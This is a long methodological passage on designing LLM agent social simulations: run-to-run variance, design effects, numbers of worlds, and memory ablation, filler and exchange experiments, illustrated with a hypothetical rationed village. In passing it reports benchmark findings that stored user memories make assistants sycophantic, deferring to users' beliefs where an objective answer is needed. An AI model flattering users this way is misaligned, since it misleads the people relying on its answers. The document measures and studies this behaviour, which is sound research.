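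Chance may have decided the outcome in this way in a simulation by Downes and colleagues. They rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly pick one of two letters, M or Q, and score points when they match their partner. The agents settled on M in 7 of the 20 runs and on Q in the other 13. With so few runs, the true share for M could be anywhere from 18% to 57%, so the two letters may be equally likely to win. Someone who had watched only one run might have looked for a reason why the agents settled on that letter.

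Interaction can also reduce a difference. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with deliberate differences instead of random ones. Its agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Presenting the same persona in a different form changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 points against four opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. In DeepSeek-V3.2, play between two agents reduced the difference. Researchers should therefore measure how much a random difference grows for each model and setting.

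### Why counting changed answers exaggerates drift

Repeated runs help only if the measure of drift doesn't turn noise into apparent change. Counting the answers that differ between the first probe and the last does exactly that. Suppose a question has two options, sharing and hoarding, and an agent picks sharing with probability p. Nothing in the run alters p, and the two askings are independent. The answer changes if the agent picks sharing and then hoarding, with probability p(1 − p), or hoarding and then sharing, with probability (1 − p)p. Adding the two gives

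P(changed) = 2p(1 − p)

If an agent chooses one of two answers with probability p = 0.8, two independent runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A study that counted changed answers to such questions would find that about 32% had changed, even though the agent's disposition had not. The probability of disagreement is highest, at 50%, when p = 0.5. For a question with more than two options, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the options.

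The count also responds weakly to real change. If support for sharing falls ten points, from p = 0.8 to q = 0.7, the probability of a changed answer rises only six points, from 32% to p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 38%.

Signed changes avoid the problem. With sharing scored as 1 and hoarding as 0, the signed change is the second answer minus the first. If the probability of sharing, p, stays the same, the signed change is +1 with probability (1 − p)p and −1 with probability p(1 − p), so its expected value is zero. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the expected value is −0.1, the true shift. Asking more questions brings the average signed change closer to the true shift, but if p stays at 0.8, the share of changed answers stays near 32%.

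In the cleanest baseline of Zheng, Luo and Luu's personality experiment, copies of Qwen3-122B answered the questionnaire twice at temperature 0.7, with no conversation and no briefing on the budget topic. Only 4% of the copies in one scenario and 21% in the other got the same five trait scores both times, so counting every changed profile as drift would give drift rates of 96% and 79%.

Signed scores also show the direction of a change. In the community-grant scenario, agents that talked became more extraverted (by 0.30 points on a five-point scale) and more neurotic (by 0.36 points) than agents that did not, and both traits shifted this way in all eight worlds where agents talked. In the workforce scenario, agreeableness and openness fell instead. The total of absolute changes would be about the same for both scenarios, which would hide this difference.

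An average of signed changes can still miss real drift when agents move in opposite directions. If rationing makes half the villagers more generous and the other half less so, the average score may stay at 70. A study should also compare the spread of scores in each arm, because chance alone would widen the spread equally in both.

### The world as the unit of replication

When 20 agents share a simulated village, their results are not independent, because one early quarrel can lower every agent's score. Testing more agents from the same village measures the effect of that quarrel more precisely, but not how much results vary between runs.

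Statisticians describe this dependence with the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between worlds. When r is 0, agents in the same world are no more alike than agents in different worlds. When r is 1, all the agents in a world have the same score. With m agents in each world, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor called the design effect:

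design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 agents per world and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Nine such worlds contain 180 agents but provide only as much information as 180 / 6.7, or about 27, independent agents. Adding more agents to each world helps little, because a world of 20 agents is equivalent to 3.0 independent agents and a world of 200 is equivalent to 3.3. The limit for a world of any size is 1/r, or about 3.3.

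*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar ceiling in a mathematical model of agents that pool their estimates of an unknown number. When nearly all the agents listen to the same prominent source, the group's final estimate can be no more accurate than one pooled from eight independent estimates, however many agents take part. When every agent listens to the same large number of others, the final estimate draws on the whole group. The theorem is about the accuracy of shared beliefs, but many agents repeating a few sources could also make villagers' values move together.

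The value of 0.3 is only illustrative. Zheng, Luo and Luu estimated r at between −0.08 and 0.13 in worlds of eight agents, so the design effect was at most 1.91, which reduced 40 agents to the equivalent of 21 independent ones. The highest estimate came from an arm in which the agents never talked, so these figures don't show that conversation made agents more alike. Each estimate is also rough because it came from only five or eight worlds, so a low one is not a good reason to go back to counting agents as independent samples.

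A simpler solution is to average the signed changes within each world and analyse those averages. When the worlds are of equal size, the estimated effect stays the same, but its uncertainty can change greatly. In a side experiment, Zheng, Luo and Luu compared three talking worlds with three silent ones, with 24 agents in each group. A test that treated the agents as independent gave a p-value of 0.00000006, while a test on the six world averages gave 0.10.

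The second figure is the lowest p-value this test can give with three worlds per arm. Six worlds can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Each talking world drifted more than every silent one, which is the most extreme division possible. The reverse would be equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. An experiment with three worlds per arm therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, however strong the effect. With four worlds per arm, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.03.

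### How many worlds a study needs

The number of worlds depends on how much their averages vary and how small an effect the study should be able to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard formula, which for villages reads:

n = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ]²

Here n is the number of worlds in each arm, σ is the standard deviation of the world averages, and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning a real effect of size Δ would produce a significant result four times out of five.

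Suppose the villages' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points and the researcher wants to detect an effect of 4 points. Then n = 2 × (2.80 × 3 / 4)² = 8.8, so each arm needs nine worlds. This formula is for a known σ, but a real study has to estimate σ from the same few worlds, which raises the number to about ten.

If the standard deviation is the same, two villages run under identical conditions would differ by six points or more about 16% of the time. The six-point effect of rationing was measured with only one village per arm, so it could easily be due to chance.

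Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of worlds needed, so detecting two points would take 36 per arm. Adding villagers is a poor substitute for adding worlds. If r is 0.3, raising the population from 20 to 100 lowers the result of the formula from 8.8 to 8.1, which still rounds up to nine worlds. Probing more copies of each villager also has limited benefit, because it reduces the noise in the answers but not the differences between histories. Using the same random draws across arms can reduce the number of worlds needed if it makes the paired worlds vary together.

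The calculation's weak point is σ, which usually comes from a pilot study. If five pilot worlds give a standard deviation of 3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6. At the upper end, the study would need more than 70 worlds per arm instead of nine. The two arms may also have different variances. In one of Zheng, Luo and Luu's scenarios, the variance of drift across talking worlds was four times that across silent ones, and in the other it was half. When the variances differ, their sum replaces 2σ² in the formula.

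Tomašević and colleagues' forum study shows how much the answer depends on the outcome measured. They ran the forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, changing only the random seed (42 to 71). The agents posted links, commented and read one another's posts. The researchers measured activity, the network of replies and the toxicity of the language, but not values. The table's last column shows the result of applying the formula above to their published means and standard deviations, without the small-sample correction.

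| Outcome | Mean over 30 runs | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect a 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 1.43 | 3 |
| Comments | 904 | 46 | 5 |
| Mean toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.016 | 20 |
| Users in the network's dense core | 80 | 9.2 | 21 |
| Clustering of the network | 0.017 | 0.005 | over 100 |

Clustering measures how often two users who both interact with a third also interact with each other. The same 30 runs give a precise estimate for comments but a rough one for clustering, so a pilot study has to measure σ on the value probe itself rather than infer it from message counts.

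The forum may also understate the variation in a village, because the forum's agents have no memory of their own. The server keeps the threads and each agent's interests, but an agent can't write down an early quarrel and return to it weeks later. The agents in Alisch and colleagues' ten worlds could, because they kept their own notes. Even so, 32 of 37 measures of the whole world met the researchers' standard for stability. For example, the hourly chance that a pair in contact would fall silent was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between worlds. Most of these measures describe networks and behaviour, so they don't show that the agents' average values would be equally stable.

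Some individual friendships also recurred across worlds. Pairs whose friendship lasted in at least four of the ten worlds were 1.9 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. Alisch and colleagues found this in only one combination of model, personas and harness, and five worlds were too few to detect it. Testing whether rationing changed a particular villager would likewise require comparing that villager's scores across many worlds, because the village average can be reliably similar even if different villagers turn ruthless each time.

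Researchers run fewer worlds than this mainly because of cost. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for long social simulations, reports its economic forecasts from a single run because repeating runs of that length would exceed a typical research budget. Its opinion study averages three runs per scenario. With three worlds per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives about seven points as the smallest effect detectable with 80% power, and the small-sample correction raises it further. A fixed budget is usually better spent on several small villages than on one large one.

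### Errors that repeat in every run

Running more seeds reduces random error but does not correct a mistake that every run shares. In the forum study, the average toxicity of simulated opening posts was 0.116, nearly four times the 0.031 of the real forum that the simulation copied. Across 30 runs, the 99% confidence interval for the simulated figure was 0.107 to 0.124, so the estimate was already quite precise and more runs would not have closed the gap. Tomašević and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the links that start discussions. In a separate set of shorter runs, neutral personas cut overall toxicity by 47%.

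An error in the harness can make the runs agree more closely. The published letter game tells the model to predict, as an outside observer, what a player will do. Downes and colleagues also tried a version that addressed the model as the player. All 20 runs then settled on M, compared with 35% of runs under the original instruction, and they reached agreement three times as fast. A researcher who had overlooked the observer instruction might have mistaken this consistency for a fact about how the agents form conventions.

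Ye and colleagues ran each version of their persona 30 times. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the plain version and 23% with the descriptive one. If they had tested only one version, the 30 runs would have given a clear result about cooperation but no sign that the other version would give the opposite result.

If the village's reflection prompt nudged agents towards harsher views whenever their notes mentioned a shortage, scores would fall in all nine rationed worlds and in none of the idle ones. To find the cause, the experimenter has to change the prompt, the memory or the model and see whether the difference between the rationed and idle worlds remains.

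## Removing an agent's memory

An agent's memory is easier to change than its prompt or model, because the harness can leave the memory out of the prompt. Researchers call the deliberate removal of one part of a system an ablation. A memory ablation removes some or all of the memory text and measures how the agent's answers change.

### Four copies of one villager

At the end of day 30, the harness saves a checkpoint of the village's full state. It then makes several copies of each villager with different memories and gives each copy the value probe. One copy keeps its whole memory, one has none, one lacks a single layer, such as the reflections, and one has filler in place of its own notes. Apart from the memory, every copy gets the same final-day prompt.

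The harness should not let the probe add to the copies' memories. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, though it measured success at tasks, not values. Its agents gathered experience in simulated households and then attempted simulated science experiments. With a memory system called mem0, agents averaged 51.7% progress when every test task started from the same saved memory, but 22.6% when the memory kept changing from task to task. A ten-question probe therefore needs ten copies, or a harness that restores the checkpoint after each question.

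Saving a checkpoint of the village only on the last day is risky, because some agents may not survive that long. In one set of runs by Ng and colleagues, only three of the 25 desert agents survived when water use was lowest, and none did at the two higher levels. The effect of memory can also reverse during a run. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents did best on simulated science tasks after building up memory for about 20 steps. By step 100 their scores had declined, sometimes below those of agents with no memory. Removing memory on day 10 could likewise have the opposite effect from removing it on day 30, so the harness should save checkpoints throughout the run.

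In the rationed village, the copies with no memory score 67 and the copies with filler score 65:

| What the prompt contains | Average score for sharing |
|---|---|
| Day 1 prompt, no memories | 70 |
| Day 30 prompt, no memories | 67 |
| Day 30 prompt, filler memory | 65 |
| Day 30 prompt, the villager's own memories | 58 |

The 12-point fall then splits into three parts:

58 − 70 = (67 − 70) + (65 − 67) + (58 − 65) = −3 − 2 − 7

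Three points come from the final day's situation or wording, two from a long prompt full of notes, and seven from the notes' contents. Without the filler copies, the experimenter would have attributed nine points to the contents.

### What a return to baseline shows

If removing the memory brings a villager's score back to about 70, the change depended on text in the memory. The present state of the village, such as the level in the tank, cannot have caused it alone. Here the score returns most of the way, to 67.

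The test's design can also guarantee a complete return, as Tallam points out in *Layered Mutability* (2026). If the experimenter empties the memory and restores the original prompt, the model receives the same prompt as a fresh agent, so the score has to return to 70, whatever happened in the village. That test is still useful for checking the harness. A score of 64 would suggest that some accumulated text, such as a rewritten profile, had survived the wipe, or that the provider had changed the model.

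Even an informative return to baseline does not show which events caused the change. The memory contains the rationing along with unrelated quarrels, daily chores and the villager's own reflections, and the ablation removes all of these. Running the same ablation in the idle village helps narrow down the cause. Suppose its villagers score 64 with their own memories and 66 with filler. Memory contents then lower the score by two points there and by seven in the rationed village, so they account for five of the six points between the villages. The remaining point is the difference between the two filler scores, which could come from the nearly empty tank.

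Those five points could still come from the shortage itself, the quarrels it set off or one harsh reflection. Finding the cause requires other interventions, such as deleting single memories or moving them to another agent.

### Blocking reading and blocking writing

The copies have all lived through the same month with a working memory, and the harness blocks their access to it only during the probe. *Generative Agents* used this design to test how believable its Smallville characters were. After two simulated days, the experimenters interviewed each agent with its full memory and with parts of it blocked, and 100 people ranked the answers. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, agents scored 29.9 with full memory, 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 with no memories at all.

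The experimenters chose not to rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. They also note that an agent without memory would have acted differently over those two days, so their figures probably understate what memory contributes to believability. A similar test of values could either understate or overstate memory's contribution.

An experimenter can instead prevent the harness from writing any memories during the run. Suppose Maria happens to refuse her neighbour water on day 3. If the harness only blocks reading on day 30, she has already retrieved the note about that refusal on day 5 and refused again, and her neighbours have reacted. If the harness never writes the note, she decides on day 5 without it. The village may then have fewer quarrels, so comparing runs with and without memory writing captures memory's effect on events as well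 as on the final answers. The experimenter also needs to repeat both kinds of run, because chance makes their histories diverge too.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) ran whole games without reflection. In these games, agents could donate to one another and gossip about who had been generous. Agents based on o4-mini still cooperated nearly 100% of the time, but those based on Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct ended up always defecting. Removing the reflections after the last round could not have revealed this, because the agents would already have made their choices.

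Removing memory throughout a run can also cause drift of its own. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gave the agents in a simulated society different moral types, such as one that cares mainly for its kin. A separate model inferred each agent's type from its behaviour and was right 89% of the time. Removing memory lowered that accuracy by 11 points, more than removing any other module. The accuracy measures how well agents fit their assigned types, not how their values change, but the drop suggests that memory can help keep an agent in character. Villagers without memory might therefore move away from their starting values simply because they stick less closely to their personas.

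Similar numbers from the two designs can mean different things. When Zeng and colleagues disabled recall on one saved memory, accuracy on questions about a long text fell 14 points, from 41.0 to 27.0%, which measures the value of looking things up in an existing record. When they ran agents without the step that condenses older history, accuracy at choosing software tools fell 13 points, from 78.7 to 65.7%, but this compares agents that had built different records from the start.

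### Why removing one layer can mislead

Many harnesses keep several kinds of accumulated text. In the desert simulation, an experimenter could delete the agents' notes and keep their rewritten profiles, or restore the original profiles and keep the notes.

Tallam tried something similar with an assistant based on GPT-4.1-mini. Its original self-description stressed caution and uncertainty, and an edited version stressed quick, decisive answers. In some conditions the assistant also had a memory of users who rewarded speed and confidence. A second model scored the assistant's answers to five workplace dilemmas, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract, on how strongly they showed the decisive style.

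| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | 2.0 |
| Edited | Empty | 7.0 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 |
| Original | Accumulated | 5.4 |

Restoring the original description while keeping the memory left 68% of the shift in place ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). The table also shows that, for the assistant with both the edited description and the memory, deleting only the memory doesn't change the score, restoring only the description lowers it by 1.6, and doing both lowers it by 5.0. Removing layers one at a time can therefore mislead, because either layer can sustain most of the shift without the other. A researcher who deleted only the memory would wrongly conclude that it had no influence. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from five tasks and one judging model.

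*AI YOU Town* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions about long conversations. Qwen-3.6-Max scored 0.641 with its full memory. Its score fell by 0.023 without its memory of events, by 0.010 without its semantic memory (the layer for general knowledge), and by 0.212 without any memory. A village study should therefore also test copies that keep only one layer. If villagers with only their reflections still score 58, the reflections are enough to sustain the whole drop in their score, even if deleting them from a full memory makes little difference.

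### Designing filler memory

The village needs filler copies because irrelevant text alone can change a model's behaviour. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that such text made some models refuse harmful requests more often and others less often.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models side with people who ask for personal advice. A stored profile of the person raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 45%, but an invented conversation unrelated to that person raised it by 9%. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% with the person's real conversations and by 15% with the invented one. Comparing only with an empty prompt would have made the whole increase look like an effect of what the models knew about the person.

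A good filler matches the real memories in everything except the content under study. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this in a study of how assistants choose settings for software tools. A biased set of memories described a user with a strong trait, such as hating to wait. A neutral set described everyday events with the same structure, format, length and level of detail. Compared with no memory, the neutral set worsened 5 to 12% of the critical settings, depending on the model, and the biased set worsened 38 to 83% of them. The researchers refined their scenarios to produce large shifts, so the biased figures are worst cases, but the gap between the two sets cannot come from length.

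*RoutePrism* (2026) added neutral padding inside the memory field until the complete prompts had the same number of tokens. In one test, it also kept the question at the same position in the prompt. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used four short sentences about a family, the weather and a cat as filler. Coding agents did not benefit from this filler, which suggests that adding arbitrary text does not help, but its length did not match that of the real memories.

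Filler can itself change an agent's behavior. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced an agent's summary of its situation with made-up facts in the same format. The agent then looked things up 18% more often than it did with no summary, possibly because the facts were inconsistent. In a second experiment, Tallam gave assistants 50 short questions and answers about software, all unrelated to their tasks. GPT-4o-mini's replies averaged 575 characters with this material and 1,580 without it, perhaps because the model copied the short answers.

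In the village, the filler should have as many notes as the real memory, with the same dates and a similar writing style. No note should describe a full tank when the prompt shows a nearly empty one. The harness should place the filler directly in the memory part of the prompt, because a search for notes relevant to sharing might return fewer filler notes than real ones. A month of birdwatching notes is still a mild experience, and could make a villager seem more content and generous. No filler is completely neutral, so the experimenter should try several and see how much the villager's scores differ between them.

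### When filler did better than memory

*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) shows in detail why these controls matter, although it measures collisions in simulated driving, not values. Once per simulated second, GPT-4o-mini chose a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, for a car on a motorway with merging traffic. The agent first drove eight practice episodes while the harness recorded memories. Jia and Li then froze the memory and tested the agent on 100 new episodes.

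They compared a memory that stored scenes as plain text with one that stored them as graphs of how vehicles moved relative to one another.

| Added to the prompt | Share of episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 |
| Text memory | 0.67 |
| Graph memory | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.80 |
| One sentence advising caution | 0.98 |

The filler contained no driving experience, but it did better than both memories (p = 0.024 and 0.029). With only the first three rows, the experimenters would have reported that experience prevented about 15 collisions per 100 episodes.

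The filler in the table is longer than necessary because it matched all the tokens that the graph memory used, including those in calls that prepared the graphs and never reached the driving prompt. A filler that matched only the tokens in the driving prompt scored 0.73, which is not clearly different from either memory. The safer conclusion is that the memories did no better than irrelevant text, not that irrelevant text is generally better.

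Scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the four fillers that Jia and Li tried, a wider gap than the apparent benefit of memory. Some fillers included a line saying that the text was safe to ignore. Deleting that line lowered the score by 5 points with one kind of filler and by 24 with another.

The fillers probably helped by making the agent more cautious. With the longest filler, the agent chose "slower" for 45% of its early manoeuvres, up from 33%. A simple program that always slowed down, with no language model, avoided a collision in 98% of episodes. A sharing score could likewise fall because a long prompt makes the answers more guarded.

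### Redrawing the experiences

Both memories in the table came from the same eight practice episodes. Jia and Li collected nine more sets of eight, with no episodes in common, and repeated the test with each. On the new sets, the agent scored between 0.11 and 0.37 with the text memory and between 0.08 and 0.48 with the graph memory, all below the 0.51 it scored with no memory. Adding either memory lowered the score by an average of 0.20 over the ten sets.

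Each memory therefore beat no memory on only one set in ten. If a set were as likely to help as to hurt, the probability that at most one in ten helped would be (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.011. Testing the first set on more driving episodes would not have revealed the problem, because every test would have used the same memories. Adding villagers to a single village has the same weakness.

Even five sets of episodes were too few to test another kind of memory. Jia and Li had a model condense each set into a rulebook of at most eight rules, which the harness put into every prompt. The first five rulebooks scored 0.97 to 0.98, so the choice of experiences seemed not to matter. They then stated in advance what result would count against that conclusion and tested five new sets. The scores were 0.98, 0.33, 0.03, 0.78 and 0.23. The successful rulebooks mostly told the agent to slow down, while the others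 apparently contained a different lesson, even though their episodes were produced in the same way.

The choice of experiences could even reverse the agent's behavior. In another test, the car ahead sometimes braked hard. With the text memory from one practice set, the agent crashed in every dangerous episode and completed every safe one. With the memory from a second set, it drove so timidly that it ran out of time in every episode. A value study that sampled only one history could wrongly report that hardship makes agents reckless, or that it makes them timid.

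These results come from one simple simulator and mainly one fairly weak model. They also depend on the setup. In small tests with the first practice set, the text memory raised the collision-free rate by 40 points when the agent acted every two seconds, but lowered it by 30 points when the agent acted three times a second. The results show only that a finding from one set of experiences may not hold for another. They do not show that the contents of a village's memories have little effect on values.

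To redraw the village's experiences, the experimenter runs several rationed worlds with different events and repeats the ablation in each. They subtract the filler score from the full-memory score within each world, then analyse those differences. If nine worlds all give a difference close to −7, memories of life under rationing reliably lower support for sharing. If one gives −7 and the others are near zero, the drop comes from the particular events in that village.

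### Checking that the ablation happened as planned

A memory ablation can go wrong before anyone interprets its scores. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) found four faults in their ablation of a question-answering system that stores its reasoning and retrieves it for later questions. After they corrected the faults, turning the memory on changed accuracy by only 1.5 points (95% interval −1.1 to 4.6). They proposed four conditions for a valid ablation based on these faults.

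Removing an agent's memory is a valid test only if the memory was working. In early experiments by Son and colleagues, the system saved its reasoning but never read it back, so the arm that was supposed to have memory ran without it too. They recommend counting how often each component runs and checking that the count is not zero. They also send one question with memory on and one with it off, and confirm that the system retrieves memories only when memory is on.

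Even a memory system that works may have nothing relevant to retrieve. Benchmark questions are usually unrelated to one another, and across the six sets that Son and colleagues checked, the system could retrieve something for only 24% of the questions. They therefore don't think their result shows whether memory helps in tasks that build on each other. In the village, the system might not retrieve any notes about rationing when asked about sharing. The full and empty copies would then answer from much the same prompt and score alike, even if those notes affect how villagers behave in the water queue. The harness should record which memories enter the prompt for each probe question.

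Second, runs must be independent. When Son and colleagues repeated a run with the same questions, the system retrieved its own earlier answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored answer. On one dataset, scores rose with each repetition in all six groups of repeated runs. Clearing the store between runs lowered accuracy on one dataset from 29% to 23%. Researchers can detect this problem by searching the store for the test questions before a run. In a village, saved answers from the first value probe could likewise hide real drift.

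The arms with and without memory should be identical in every other way. On one multiple-choice test, memory appeared to raise accuracy by 37 points, but the experimenters had corrected the code that reads the chosen letter from the model's reply only in the arm with memory. Once both arms used the same code, the difference fell to one point. Son and colleagues advise comparing the requests sent in each arm, which should differ in exactly one field. That comparison may not reveal a fault in how the software reads replies, so both arms should also use the same scoring code.

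Comparing requests also cannot detect conditions that change over time. The arm with memory always ran first, and the arm without memory, which ran later, had more failures. In one comparison that the experimenters left out of their average, a server outage left 17 questions unanswered in the arm without memory, while the arm with memory had failed on only one. Counting the failures as wrong answers made memory look 7.1 points better, while dropping those questions made it look 0.6 points worse. Alternating which arm runs first keeps this bias from always favouring the same arm.

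Finally, the effect has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Son and colleagues estimated that scores on two datasets could vary by 9 or 10 points either way, more than any difference between systems that they had planned to report. Estimates from within a single run had suggested only half that uncertainty. When they cleared the store between runs, the variation fell to about one point, which suggests that the retrieved answers had caused most of it. The village's copies need the same check, because the two-point gap between no memory (67) and filler (65) means little if identical copies differ by that much when the harness probes them again.

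## Exchanging memories between agents

Blanking out the rationed villagers' notes raised their scores, so part of the original drop depended on what the notes contained. But blanking them out can't show whether the same notes would lower the score of an agent that never lived through a shortage. To find out, the experimenter moves the notes into another agent, the host, and gives it the value probe.

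### Two histories and two hosts

The host supplies the persona prompt, the present situation and the harness's instructions, so the memory is the only part of the prompt that moves. The simplest exchange uses the same character twice. Maria lives in both the rationed village and the idle one, so on day 30 there are two sets of Maria's memories and two situations to pair them with, one with a nearly empty tank and one with a full tank. The base model stays the same throughout.

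The harness saves both villages on day 30 and builds four copies of each villager, one for every combination of memory and situation. Two copies keep the memory that goes with their situation, and two receive the memory from the other village. All four answer the same probe. Suppose the averages are:

| Host's situation | Memories of rationing | Memories of an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| Tank nearly empty | 58 | 63 |
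| Tank full | 62 | 64 |

The main effect of memory is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two hosts:

[(58 − 63) + (62 − 64)] / 2 = −3.5

The main effect of the host is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two memories:

[(58 − 62) + (63 − 64)] / 2 = −2.5

Together they make up the six points between the two villages. The interaction measures how much the effect of memory depends on the host:

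(58 − 63) − (62 − 64) = −3

Memories of rationing lower the score by five points when the host's tank is nearly empty but by only two when it is full, so the average of 3.5 describes neither host. The ablation attributed five of the six points to the contents of memory, but the exchange shows that this figure holds only when the tank is nearly empty.

As with the ablation, the experimenter needs several pairs of villages, and should calculate the three effects within each pair before analysing them.

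All four copies should go through the same export and import, including the two that get their own memories back. Then, if the transfer loses the notes' dates or importance scores, it affects every copy and not only the exchanged ones. The copies also have to stay separate. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents use stored facts and ran each test on its own copy of the saved memory. Where a system didn't allow copying, they rebuilt the memory by repeating the agent's history in a new session.

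### Transfers that cannot fail

If the model is frozen, moving everything an agent has accumulated into an identical host makes the host a copy of that agent. The copy must answer as the first agent would, whether or not the shortage affected the first agent's values, so the transfer provides no evidence about values. Like a complete memory wipe, it can only check that the harness works.

An exchange is informative when the host differs from the agent that formed the memories, or when the experimenter transfers only part of the memory. The host can differ in its situation, as above, or in its persona prompt. Suppose the experimenter gives Maria's memories to Tomas, whose prompt describes a hard bargainer. If the memories lower his score as much as they lowered hers, their effect doesn't depend on her persona. Giving the same memory to different base models tests something else and needs a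 separate design.

### Swapped memories in PersistBench

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a simple memory exchange on chat assistants and measured two kinds of failure, neither of which is a change in values. Each test paired a question with 4 to 16 stored notes about the user. An assistant failed for sycophancy if it deferred to the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer, and for leakage if it brought in notes from an unrelated part of the user's life. It answered each question three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail.

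In a subsample of 50 tests, the experimenters kept the questions but replaced each set of notes with the notes from another test chosen at random. The table shows the range of failure rates across models.

| Failure | Original notes | Swapped notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 59–100% | 6–42% |
| Leakage | 4–59.5% | 2–20% |

The swapped notes have the same form and source as the originals, so the mere presence of notes about a user can't explain the original failure rates. Pulipaka and colleagues take the drop as strong causal evidence that the content of the memories drives the failures.

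The drop probably overstates what memories do in ordinary use, because a search program generated the combinations of notes and questions and favoured those that most reliably made models fail. Swapping the notes breaks up these combinations. Nobody selects a villager's memories to lower a sharing score, so an exchange between villages should have a smaller effect.

The two columns also seem to cover different tests. A failure rate of 59% is impossible with 50 tests, so the original rates must come from the full set of 200. That mismatch can't explain drops in sycophancy of 53 to 88 points, but a village study should probe the same villagers in every cell.

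In a separate control, five models answered all 200 sycophancy questions without notes and still failed about 30% on average. The scoring may explain some of these failures, because the model that judged the answers could see the user's beliefs even when the assistant could not, and may have counted chance agreement as deference. If a village study uses a model to score free-text answers, the experimenter should not show it which memories each agent received.

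*PersistBench* also reports that when the experimenters let through only notes that closely resembled the question, the average rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, even though the stored notes were the same. Failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. In the village, the harness might retrieve notes about the shortage when the tank is nearly empty and notes about chores when it is full. The three-point interaction between memory and host could then come entirely from which notes the harness retrieves. Repeating the exchange with the same fixed list of notes in both hosts would test this.

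### What happened and what the agent wrote about it

A villager's memory mixes records of events with the agent's own commentary. For example, the harness wrote "The tank is a quarter full", and the model, writing as Maria, reflected that she puts her own household first. A partial exchange moves only the records or only the commentary.

Suppose the host with the full tank scores 66 with filler memory and 62 with the whole memory of the rationed month. The experimenter then tests it separately with only the event log and only the reflections. If the log gives 65 and the reflections give 62, the facts of the shortage barely change the host's answers, while Maria's conclusions change them as much as the whole memory does. If the log alone gives 62, the facts are enough to produce the full change without her interpretation.

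The log is not fully neutral, because it includes the agents' own choices. For example, Maria's refusal on day 3 was a chance outcome, and her refusal on day 5 followed from it. An experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the shortage itself should separate these choices from what the engine imposed, such as the water level and the ration. The harness must also probe the host before it reflects, because otherwise the host will write its own conclusions and events and conclusions will be mixed again.

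Letting the host reflect can itself be a useful experiment. The experimenter gives the log to ten fresh copies of Maria, and each writes its own reflections. If nearly all of them conclude that her household comes first, the events lead reliably to that view. If only two do, the original reflection was one of several Maria could have drawn from the log, and it was chance that the village's later history followed from that one.

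Records and commentary can have very different effects even when they describe the same experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows this for success at puzzles with coloured grids, not for values. GPT-5.4 solved 76.6% of new puzzles when its memory held the raw records of earlier ones, but only 43.2% when it had to keep rewriting those records into general lessons. It solved 70.0% when it could add lessons but couldn't edit the old ones or see them while writing. So most of the damage came from lessons that built on earlier lessons, and reflections in a simulated society build on one another in much the same way.

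Some of the lessons described things that had never happened. One gave a rule for puzzles in which a stroke of a letter-like shape moves, although none of the six kinds of puzzle in the run worked like that. The experimenters traced the rule to a recurring line in failed program code, which the model had apparently read as a deliberate step. A villager's reflection could likewise describe a neighbour as greedy when no event supports it. Checking the reflections against the log would show how much of the drift is based on invented events.

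### Deleting a single entry

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* also narrows the test to one memory. Agents in a simulated online shop had to find and buy a product that matched a description. A model had written eight short procedures based on 128 perfect purchases. The last was to keep going to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, with no rule for when to give up. The experimenters deleted that procedure and left the other seven unchanged.

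| Agent | Memory | Perfect purchases out of 50 | Page-turning clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | All eight procedures | 7 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Without the eighth | 14 | 181 |
| GPT-5-mini | All eight procedures | 18 | 559 |
| GPT-5-mini | Without the eighth | 23 | 246 |

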